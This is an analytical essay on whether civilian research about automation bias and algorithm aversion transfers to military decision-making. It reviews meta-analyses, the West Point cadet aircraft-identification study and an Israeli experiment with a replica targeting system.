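# Do civilian findings on human-AI interaction hold in military settings?

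## What civilian research has found, and what it means for a finding to transfer

Research on human-AI interaction examines whether people check, follow or ignore a machine's advice. Most experiments have used students, online volunteers or civilian professionals such as doctors, who worked through a set of cases in a safe setting. Armed forces now take the same kind of advice in war. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, reviewed the public evidence up to September 2024 and focused on three cases: Project Maven in the United States, the war in Ukraine, and the war in Gaza, where the Israeli military reportedly used systems named Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. They cautioned that outsiders can rarely tell what part such software played in a particular use of force.

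Michael Hay, a research psychologist with the US Army's Center for the Army Profession and Leadership, argued in an essay for the Modern War Institute that the Army cannot assume civilian lessons will carry over to the battlefield. Hay wrote that academic studies can reveal patterns but cannot reproduce extreme fatigue, sustained danger, broken communications and life-and-death pressure. This is a reason to doubt that civilian findings apply to soldiers, but it does not show that they are wrong for soldiers. Some may hold in full, others may hold in a weaker or stronger form, and some may reverse.

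### The basic terms

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. One example is a program that marks a vehicle in drone footage as a probable tank, for an officer to confirm or reject. The category is older than AI. Nadibaidze and colleagues include in it air-defence software that detects objects in the sky, and even a simple formula that gives an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. They distrust the word "support" because it presumes that the software helps, when in many instances the software appears to diminish the human role. Newer systems learn from data, and users often cannot follow how they get from input to output.

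Automation bias means relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who described it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on the aid's wrong advice, as when a gunner fires on a friendly vehicle that the aid has labelled hostile. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the aid gave no prompt, as when a sentry misses an intruder because the motion sensor did not go off.

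Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people give an algorithm's advice less weight than it deserves, or less than they would give the same advice from a person. For example, an analyst might drop a forecasting program after one bad miss, even though its record is still better than the analyst's own. Other people follow the same advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) discusses this pattern as algorithm appreciation.

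Calibrated trust is reliance that rises and falls with the aid's accuracy. For example, a driver with calibrated trust follows the navigation system on main roads but overrules it on farm tracks, where its maps are poor.

### What the civilian experiments found

The standard reference for several years was *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (a measure of spread), with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means that one group's average is half a standard deviation above the other's.

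People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = -0.23). The loss was concentrated in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options (g = -0.27). Many military judgments also take this form, such as choosing between hostile and friendly, or between engaging and holding. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19) but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

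The results depended largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = -0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrated this with a set of experiments that kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same and changed only the task. The AI scored 73% at spotting fake hotel reviews, while people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. The AI also scored 73% at classifying photographs of birds, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. They suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

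The same group has since automated this analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and screen studies and extract their data. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. As before, people with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = -0.35). The second estimate uses only 171 effect sizes because few experiments tested the AI alone.

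Which baseline matters to an army depends on what it is deciding. If it will keep a person in the decision for legal or ethical reasons, it needs to know whether that person does better with the aid than alone, and civilian research finds that people do, on average. If it is deciding whether the person adds anything to the machine, the civilian results are much less encouraging.

The update's scope limits what an army can learn from it. It covers only generative AI, leaving out simple predictive models, shallow classifiers and rule-based aids, which closely resemble much of the software already in military use. It also includes only peer-reviewed papers in English and excludes technical reports, the form in which defence laboratories often publish. The two syntheses also disagree on whether the type of participant matters. The 2024 synthesis found that it made no significant difference. In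 the 2026 synthesis, online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat that comparison as exploratory because crowdworkers may also have done different tasks with different systems.

Average performance can also hide what happens when the aid is wrong. An aid that is right nine times in ten can raise a user's average while making their judgment much worse in the tenth case, which in a targeting cell may involve a family in a car. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a pooled estimate from the clinical literature that erroneous decision support raises the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%.

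A single experiment on mammograms found a far larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, against 79.7% when it was correct. Moderately experienced readers fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience reduced the effect but did not come close to removing it. The experiment's design partly explains the gap between this result and the pooled 26%. The experimenters invented the system and chose its error rate, so they measured how people respond to advice they believe in, and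 clinics may not see advice that is wrong so often after such a convincing start.

The broadest synthesis of research on aversion to AI is *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI (d = 0.27, on a scale much like g) when they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need to tailor the decision to the individual case. Otherwise they favoured the human, and more strongly (d = -0.50). Whether civilians trust algorithms therefore depends on how they see the task, so there is no single finding to transfer to military settings. Soldiers may see their tasks quite differently from patients or shoppers.

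### Military questions, student participants

Civilian and military research overlap. Armed forces paid for or hosted much of the early work on automated aids, often to prevent friendly fire, and some of the best-known results come from students performing military tasks.

Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma, and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Some students had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Overreliance on the aid was about twice as common as neglect of it (probabilities of 0.27 and 0.13), and was more common at every level of reliability. The task and images were military, but the participants were students with nothing at stake.

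Canada's defence research agency studied the same problem. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarised its project with the University of Toronto and a contractor on how people decide whether a figure in their sights is friend or enemy. Three of the experiments examined the reliability of an identification aid. Users' trust in the aid guided how much they used it, but did not necessarily match its reliability. Users were more sensitive to the aid's reliability when a display showed it by visibly degrading a graphical element, and they relied on the aid more appropriately when this information was integrated with the rest of the display than when it was shown separately.

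Some of these studies include soldiers, usually in small numbers. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, from 2003, used twelve. *Leading the Convoy* compared 126 undergraduates with 29 members of US special operations forces, using the same software, in which participants choose a convoy route while a human adviser and an automated one disagree. Comparisons of this kind are rare and useful, but the students' average age was 19 and the soldiers' was 38, so any difference between the groups could come from military training or from age and life experience.

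A study can therefore be military in its funding, task and pictures while its participants and their circumstances are civilian. It is more useful to ask how a study differs from the situation in which an army wants to use its result than to label the study military or civilian.

### What it means for a finding to transfer

External validity is the degree to which a study's result holds for other people, systems, outcomes and settings. The methodologists Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley set out these four dimensions in 1963, and AI evaluators still use them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a result from one model version, one narrow task and users familiar with AI may not hold for other models, other tasks or less experienced users.

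The camouflage experiment differs from military use on each dimension. The participants were students, whereas a force would want to know about trained observers. The system was an aid of fixed reliability that no enemy was trying to fool. The outcome was a correct answer about a slide, whereas a commander cares about deaths among friendly troops, civilian deaths and missed attackers, which are not equally serious. Attitudes are even further from what a commander cares about, and *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* found stronger appreciation of AI in people's reported views than in their behavior. The setting was a laboratory, with no chain of command, no rules of engagement (a force's orders on when its members may use force) and no sleepless night beforehand.

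A finding may also transfer only in direction, so that the effect keeps its sign in the new setting, or in size as well. Dratsch's radiologists illustrate the difference within one experiment. Wrong advice lowered accuracy in all three experience groups, but the drop was about 60 percentage points for the inexperienced and 37 for the very experienced.

The kind of transfer an army needs depends on the decision it is making. To justify teaching soldiers about automation bias, it only needs to know that the bias runs in the same direction in the field as in civilian studies. To decide whether to issue an aid, it also needs to know the size of the bias in the field, because planners must weigh the errors the aid will prevent against the errors it will cause.

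Differences between people are the easiest to handle, and there is a formula for it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, asked when researchers may carry a causal effect from one population to another, a property they call transportability. Suppose a randomised trial in Los Angeles has measured a treatment's effect in every age group, and New York's population is older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the effect for New York is the Los Angeles result for each age, weighted by that age group's share of New Yorkers:

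$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

Here z is a type of person, and do(x) means that the experimenter imposes treatment x. The first term under the sum is the probability of outcome y for type z in the original study. The asterisk marks the new population, so the second term is the share of type z in that population.

In an invented example to illustrate the formula, x is a piece of wrong advice and y is the event that the user follows it. Novices follow wrong advice 20% of the time and trained users 8%. The civilian study recruits mostly novices, while the military force consists mostly of trained users.

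| Type of user | Follows wrong advice | Share of civilian sample | Share of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| Trained | 8% | 20% | 90% |
| **Weighted rate** | | **17.6%** | **9.2%** |

The civilian rate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 8 = 17.6%. The predicted rate for the force is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2%. Using the civilian figure for the force would give almost twice the predicted rate. Correcting it requires a count of who serves in the force, but no new experiment.

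Now suppose the force has been awake for thirty hours, and fatigue changes the trained users' rate from 8% to q. If novices stay at 20%, the force's rate is 2% plus 0.9 times q. If q is still 8%, the force's rate is still 9.2%. If q is a little over 17%, the trained force does no better than the civilian sample. If q is 30%, the force's rate is 29%, about three times the forecast. Fatigue could also lower q by making people warier. In a Berlin laboratory experiment, sleep-deprived participants checked their aid more carefully.

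The civilian data cannot determine q, because every trained user in the study was rested. Adding more rested participants would make the 8% estimate more precise but still leave q unknown.

Pearl and Bareinboim express this with selection diagrams. An analyst draws the causes and effects in a problem and marks each point where the two populations might differ. If the mix of types is marked, the analyst needs to reweight. If the outcome is marked, the same type of person may respond differently in the new population, and the formula above no longer applies. If every variable is marked, the populations share no known mechanism and no experimental result can transfer between them. Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that the populations don't differ there, and somebody has to defend that assumption. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make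 assumptions in private".

They also warn that the same label can mean different things in different populations. In a variant of their example, the trial records language skill, which has no effect on the treatment's outcome but tends to go with age. New Yorkers with a given level of skill may be older or younger than Angelenos with the same level, so an effect measured for each level of skill may not carry over. "Trained" is a similar label. It may stand for fifteen years of reading mammograms or a six-week course on new software, and an analyst who reweights by it treats the two as the same.

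The weights also need care when the aid changes the trait used to sort people. For example, people may check the evidence less closely once they have an aid. An analyst who sorts users by how closely they check must then weight each level of checking by how common it is among people using the aid, because a count taken before the aid was introduced gives the wrong answer.

### Three predictions about war

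Most of the argument about soldiers and AI concerns q, which is how conditions of war change the response of a given kind of person. Writers have made three conflicting predictions about this.

The first view is that automation bias will be worse in war. Hay argues this in the Modern War Institute essay, as do legal scholars who study targeting. One reason is tempo, because tired and overloaded leaders already rely on mental shortcuts, and a quick, confident answer from a machine is a very convenient one. Another is blame. Hay argues that a commander who trusts personal judgment and gets it wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the software can say it was the most advanced tool available. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) drew on the reported Israeli systems to argue that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort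 oversight, to the point where the software constrains or even excludes meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Nadibaidze and colleagues see a similar risk that people will not think critically enough about targets. Opacity adds to this risk, since an officer who cannot see why the software chose a target has little to check.

The mechanisms are plausible, but the prediction is more confident than the direct evidence for them justifies, and much of that evidence is itself civilian. Hay relies on NASA flight-deck experiments in which crews with electronic checklists tended to follow wrong automated cues, and talked less with one another before deciding than crews with paper checklists did. Applying that result to an Army staff assumes that the direction of the effect transfers. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the findings on time pressure as ambiguous and says the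 effect may depend on the task. Blame could also either strengthen or weaken automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of the bias appears to vary with accountability, and an army that punished officers for following bad advice would give them a reason to check it. Hay concedes that nobody yet knows how strong the bias will be in units under the stress of combat.

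The second prediction is that soldiers will show less automation bias than civilians, because armed forces select and train them. The radiologists offer some support, since the most experienced lost the least. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* adds support from earlier work, which found that experts are often more averse to algorithms than laypeople are. Researchers have also compared West Point cadets with the general public. Even writers who expect the worst propose remedies that depend on training making people less likely to follow wrong advice. Hay wants leaders who have practised questioning AI, and Nadibaidze and colleagues recommend training and practical guidance.

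Training may not protect soldiers from a machine's errors if it teaches them only to operate the software. Radiologists with long experience can read the image themselves. A soldier who has learned to operate a targeting program, but has never done the analyst's job without it, may be unable to see that the program is wrong. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right that people judge advice well on tasks they do well unaided, the protection comes from skill at the underlying task. It should then weaken wherever the machine has become much better than the person, which is where a force most wants to use the machine.

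Others expect military users to be averse to AI advice because the stakes are high. This claim comes mainly from consumer and forecasting research that did not study soldiers. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) cites evidence that ethical concerns increase aversion when automated advice influences high-risk decisions. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* summarises a meta-analysis in which people who had to act on advice generally preferred a human source, while people who judged it as bystanders rated AI advice as equally valid. People were more open to AI when little was at stake. Applied to war, these findings predict that officers will admire a system in a demonstration but ignore it when lives depend on its answer.

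In one experiment with a military task, by contrast, people relied on automation more heavily in higher-risk scenarios (Lyons and Stokes 2012, as reported in Pearson 2016). Pearson cautions that the experiment had only 40 participants and that the human adviser's recommendations may have been inconsistent, which could have led people to rely on the machine whatever the risk. Laboratory stakes are also imaginary, and no participant in this experiment or the consumer studies faced a decision that could kill someone.

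More than one of the three predictions can hold at once, because they concern two different rates: how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. The first prediction is that people will follow wrong advice more often, and the second is that they will do so less often. The third, aversion, mainly raises the rate at which they reject right advice. A unit could do badly on both rates, as the students shown the Fort Sill slides did. An experiment that counts only responses to wrong advice cannot separate the second prediction from the third, because a soldier who ignores the aid altogether will never follow its wrong advice and will appear perfectly trained on that measure.

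## West Point cadets compared with the general public

A study at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, is the closest thing to a direct test of whether civilian findings hold in military settings. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets an aircraft-identification task that two of the researchers had earlier given to about 9,000 adults in nine countries. The cadets followed wrong advice from an AI less than half as often as members of the public of similar age and education. This fits the prediction that military selection and training protect people from a machine's errors. But the cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, some of which could produce the same result.

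### One round of the task

In each round, the participant sees a picture of an aircraft and decides whether it belongs to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. A guide shows three features to check: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Everyone starts with five practice rounds, which have clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten real rounds follow, five easier and then five harder. In these, participants have 10 or 7 seconds to answer and can see only part of the aircraft. In the harder rounds, one of the three features can be completely hidden.

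Suppose a cadet first identifies an aircraft as "enemy". A supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then sends a message identifying it as friendly. According to the message, the teammate has either undergone extensive testing and training for the job or is still going through it. The cadet sees a reminder of the first answer and then gives a final answer of "enemy" or "friendly".

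The experiment has nine conditions. Eight of them combine one of two kinds of adviser, one of two descriptions of the adviser's testing, and either right or wrong advice. In the ninth, the participant is told that the team cannot get through, receives no advice, and keeps their first answer.

The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right, and no algorithm or analyst looked at the pictures. An adviser with "extensive" testing was therefore no more accurate than one still in training. With only two possible answers, the advice was no more accurate than a coin toss, though nothing in the messages indicated this. This affects how to read the results, because someone who ignored every message would have made no commission errors and, on average, lost no accuracy.

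### AI knowledge in the nine-country study

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) designed the task for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* to find out how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. They expected complete novices to distrust AI, people with a little knowledge to trust it too much, and the well informed to rely on it about as much as was warranted. This would be a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

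Each person received a score for background in AI, based on quiz questions, exposure to the topic, and experience with programming and AI applications. After advice from an AI, people with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for people with middle scores and 16% for those with the highest.

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the hump in the middle of the curve as automation bias, but their measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The curve therefore shows which people change their answers on an AI's advice, and these may not be the people who make the most mistakes with it. The top of the scale is also based on few people, since only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

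Skill at the task mattered too. People who misidentified every aircraft in practice later switched their answers on an AI's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

Horowitz and Kahn had defended using the general public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. The West Point survey later tested that assumption.

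### What the cadets did

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 people in the public survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were all taking West Point's compulsory course in international relations. In May 2025 the course director invited 529 of them by email, offering a small amount of course credit. Of those invited, 236 finished the survey, half of them within 12 minutes.

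The main results use only the easier rounds with AI advice, because in those rounds participants could see that the advice was wrong by checking the aircraft against the guide. Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public in 9.0%. The paper's statistical model estimates rates about twice as high, at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The two sets of figures have different denominators. Kahn and colleagues do not state this, but it follows from their counts. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, for a total of 1,180. Four of the nine conditions include AI advice, so about 524 of those rounds should have included it. The raw percentage for cadets is based on 516 rounds, so it must include rounds where the AI was right, in which nobody could follow wrong advice. The model includes only the rounds where the AI was wrong, which are roughly half.

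| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switches to the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share if the AI was wrong in half of them | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Rate predicted by the model | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The higher figures are the right measure of how often people follow wrong advice when they receive it. The small remaining difference is unsurprising because the model also adjusts for practice accuracy, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI, and excludes some rounds.

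After those adjustments, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 0.39 times the public's. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported coefficient and its standard error, runs from roughly 0.19 to 0.81. This is fairly strong evidence that the cadets were less likely to follow wrong advice, but the size of the difference is uncertain because they made only 20 of these errors in total.

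Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did (44.4% and 45.1% of the same rounds). They had expected less aversion among cadets, and they concluded that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not make them more willing to accept correct advice. The figures cannot support that conclusion. If the AI was right in about half of the 516 rounds, the cadets' 229 "rejections" would be nearly nine in ten of the rounds where it was right.

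The most likely explanation is the scoring rule, which counts advice as followed only when a participant switches to match it. If a cadet correctly answers "friendly", the AI also answers "friendly" and the cadet keeps that answer, the rule seems to count this as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The study therefore doesn't establish whether cadets share the strong aversion that Schneier (2026) reported in *AI for Military Support* from experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

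Cadets changed their minds less often than the public, switching 6.5% of the time compared with 11.6%. The paper's summary tables put overall switching at 14% and 23% without explaining the discrepancy, so the ratio is more reliable than the rates. Cadets switched about as often for a human analyst (6.1%) as for an AI (6.5%), so their resistance to wrong AI advice may be partly a resistance to advice of any kind. That resistance does no harm when the adviser is right only half the time, but it would be a serious drawback with an aid that was right 95% of the time.

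The adviser's described test record influenced the cadets. They switched 8.5% of the time when the message described extensive testing and 4.6% when it described testing as unfinished, while the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as the calibrated trust that West Point tries to teach. A well-tested aid usually deserves more reliance, but in this experiment the adviser described as tested was no more accurate, so the cadets were responding to a claim about accuracy. The same habit would cause them to make mistakes if an aid's makers had exaggerated its testing.

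### Whether training explains the gap

West Point training plausibly shapes how cadets view AI. All cadets go through basic military training, and the academy has built AI into its curriculum. Cadets knew more about AI than the public sample did, and 14% of them answered both quiz questions correctly. They were both more enthusiastic about AI and warier of it. When asked whether AI is more accurate than humans, the public agreed by a net 26.6 percentage points, while cadets disagreed by a net 6.9 points. Cadets can also expect to use AI in combat, so they have a reason to learn when to doubt it.

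Kahn and colleagues concede early on that they "cannot definitively prove" that training is the cause, but their conclusion goes further, suggesting that education can reduce such biases. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), omits this caution. But nobody tested these cadets before their training or compared them with untrained cadets.

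The regression is some evidence against the idea that lessons about AI explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often. Once the model includes which group a person belongs to, background in AI has no detectable effect on following wrong advice. The model assumes a straight-line relationship, so it could miss a hump like the one in the nine-country data. Even so, being a cadet predicts fewer errors, and that could reflect anything that sets cadets apart from the public, including the admissions process that selected them and the fact that their course director asked them to take part.

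Skill at the task is probably the most important of these differences. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, where guessing would give 50%. Many of the public sample could hardly do the task, or did not try, even with clear pictures, feedback and unlimited time. People who are guessing have little reason to keep their first answer, so it is sensible for them to follow an adviser, but the scoring counts this as automation bias whenever the advice is wrong. If people judge advice better on tasks they do well, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, we would expect the cadets' result even if military training contributed nothing.

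The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice accuracy, but five practice rounds are a crude test of skill. Among people who are mostly guessing, the difference between two right answers and four is largely luck. In the much larger nine-country sample, people with better practice scores did switch less. A more convincing check would compare the cadets with only those members of the public who had shown they could do the task.

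However, wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. If the cadets' greater skill also made their first answers more accurate in the real rounds, it counts in their favour that they were misled less often than the public despite having more chances to be misled.

Skill may also make people slow to take good advice. In a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI agent gave more explainable recommendations, but that people who rated themselves as experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. The West Point scoring could not detect such reluctance among cadets.

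The two groups also answered at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became everyday tools in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology, that the average person's grasp of AI may not have changed much, especially outside the United States, and that training is the most important difference between the groups anyway. The aircraft task has not changed, but people's response to an AI adviser could have. The reply also assumes that training is the most important difference, which is what the study needs to show.

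The matched public's average background score was 0.25, close to where switching peaked on the nine-country curve. If three years of exposure to chatbots have raised such people's scores, they should now switch less, which would narrow the gap. The two papers weight the score differently, so this suggests at most the direction of the delay's effect.

The groups also differ in sex and nationality. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public sample, but the model adjusts for sex and shows no effect. Nationality is a bigger problem because the public sample comes from nine countries and the model does not adjust for country, although Horowitz and Kahn did in their original analysis. Comparing the cadets with Americans alone would remove the problem but would leave only about 80 members of the public, if the nine countries contributed equally.

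Even if the two groups matched perfectly, the result would apply only to people answering a short survey in peacetime. Participants were not tired or in danger, and no wrong answer brought down an aircraft. In the invented example of the force awake for thirty hours, a study like this could improve the estimate for rested, trained users, but it could not be used to estimate q. The scoring also leaves out the harder rounds, where participants could not check the advice themselves. Those rounds are closer to much of what a soldier faces, and people in the nine-country study switched more often in them.

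The experiment also did not measure omission errors. Participants who received no advice had no second chance to answer, so the results could not show whether cadets would overlook an enemy aircraft because no alert had sounded.

The cadets are also unusual within the army. Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with non-commissioned officers, other branches and officers later in their careers. For now, the result is a good reason for an army not to assume that its young officers will make errors at the civilian rate, but the army can't tell from it how many errors a course on AI would prevent.

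### Earlier experiments with military participants

Kahn and colleagues overstate their results when they call them "the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population". In August and September 2024, about eight months before the West Point survey, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets footage with correct, incorrect or no AI labels. They reported the experiment in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026). Both teams published in 2026, so they may not have known of each other's work. A 2003 study of combat identification aids had also used twelve soldiers as participants.

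An earlier paper, *Leading the Convoy*, also compared military and civilian users. Members of US special operations forces were more likely than students to choose the route that neither the human adviser nor the automated one had recommended. They also saw less risk in the situation and found the work less demanding. Fewer of them followed the automated tool, but with only 29 in the sample, that difference could be due to chance. Their behaviour resembles the cadets' general reluctance to change an answer on someone else's advice.

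The West Point study still supports a narrower claim, because it measured how often a military group followed wrong AI advice and compared that rate with the rate among civilians of similar age and education.

### What officers say they trust

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic-level decisions (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge descriptions of imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects their judgments. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, Lushenko varied nine attributes covering how a force would use the technology, for what outcomes and with what oversight.

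The officers' trust depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. In a version of the essay for the Brookings Institution, Lushenko (2024) added that service members on the whole questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-peer, a country of roughly equal military strength. Lushenko and Robert Sparrow studied future officers in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024) because researchers often assume that junior personnel will trust AI in war.

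These surveys measure what people say about trust, and the West Point data show how much that can differ from what they do. Cadets scored slightly higher than the public on the index of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59), yet changed their answers about half as often. They doubted that AI is more accurate than people, but took an AI's advice as readily as a human analyst's. Attitudes to AI also did not predict who followed wrong advice.

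Part of the reason is that survey respondents judge AI in general or a hypothetical system, whereas a person who has just identified an aircraft also has their own answer and some sense of how good it is. An officer at a war college also knows that the profession values human oversight and can endorse it in a survey without consequence. With seven seconds to decide, the same officer might accept the machine's answer because there is no time to check it, or keep their first answer because there is no time to reconsider.

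Stated trust still has some connection with behaviour. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) cites earlier research that treats trust as a precursor to reliance. In the nine-country study, people with above-average trust in AI switched more often when the algorithm was described as well tested, while those with less trust paid little attention to its test record. Lushenko's surveys can therefore help identify which safeguards would make officers willing to accept a system. To learn how often those officers would catch its mistakes, an army has to give them wrong advice and record what they do.

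## Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

An Israeli study comes closer than the aircraft task to decisions about killing. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky replicated the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes less readily when the intelligence came from the AI than from human officers. This is the best evidence so far for the prediction that high stakes make soldiers averse to a machine's advice. It is hard to reconcile with press reports from Gaza in which an Israeli officer described approving an AI system's targets in about 20 seconds each.

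### The two experiments

The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a survey experiment in which military personnel assess intelligence from either an AI or human analysts about a simulated target. The researchers wanted to know whether people who decide on strikes defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because they doubt the AI and are unsure who would answer for its mistakes.

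For example, two participants might read the same file on a suspected militant in an apartment block, with one told that software produced it and the other that intelligence officers did. If people approve the strike more often when told that officers produced the file, the difference must come from how they regard the source.

According to Shereshevsky's summary of the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants approved more strikes when the source was human. The gap was largest when the strike would cause high collateral damage, the military term for incidental harm to civilians and their property. Shereshevsky adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias, which legal and ethical scholars often assume occurs in this setting.

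A reader who commented on Schneier's post about the study, citing the paper's figures and tables, reports that both experiments compared an AI with human analysts and that the second also showed participants three points of source data for each scenario. The reader adds that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

Participants were least willing to rely on the AI when many civilians might die. This points in the same direction as the consumer research, in which people turned away from AI advice as the stakes rose. It also counts against Hay's argument that officers will rely on software because it protects them from blame if things go wrong, since that protection should be most valuable when many civilians may die. However, survey participants don't face an inquiry afterwards, so the experiments test this argument only weakly.

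The abstract reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", but the gap may still be small, because a sample of 2,015 can reveal a fairly small one. "Military personnel" is also a broad category, and few people in any army approve air strikes. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations, and wants future work to establish when people rely on AI more and when they rely on it less.

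### Aversion without a right answer

The West Point researchers knew which advice was correct, although their scoring of rejected advice was flawed. The Israeli study compared how often people approved strikes recommended by each source, but its scenarios had no right answers for scoring those approvals.

The experiments therefore show that participants gave the AI's advice less weight than the same advice from a person. They do not show that participants gave it too little weight, because that would require knowing how accurate the system was. An officer who correctly believes that a new system makes more mistakes than experienced analysts has a good reason to approve fewer of its targets.

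Approval rates alone cannot show whether caution helped. Suppose officers review 100 proposed strikes, 80 of which are sound and 20 of which would hit the wrong person. They approve 70 when the proposals come from a human and 60 when they come from an AI.

| | Human source | AI source, helpful caution | AI source, harmful caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound strikes approved (of 80) | 60 | 60 | 50 |
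| Mistaken strikes approved (of 20) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total approved** | **70** | **60** | **60** |

In the middle column, distrust of the AI prevented every mistaken strike without stopping any sound ones. In the last column, the ten strikes it prevented were all sound. A study that recorded only the totals would report the same aversion to the AI in both cases.

The finding of no automation bias has a similar limit. The experiments show that participants did not defer to the AI more than to human officers, but they may have deferred too much to both. Someone who approved nearly every strike from both sources, while checking almost nothing, would show no automation bias by this comparison.

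An experiment could score whether participants correctly identify a man as a militant, because that question has a factual answer. The decision also depends on whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive, which is a legal and moral judgment on which competent officers may disagree.

### What explanations do to reliance

According to Shereshevsky, more detailed information eliminated the gap between AI and human sources. The claim in the abstract is slightly weaker: explainable features reduced aversion and prompted more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations.

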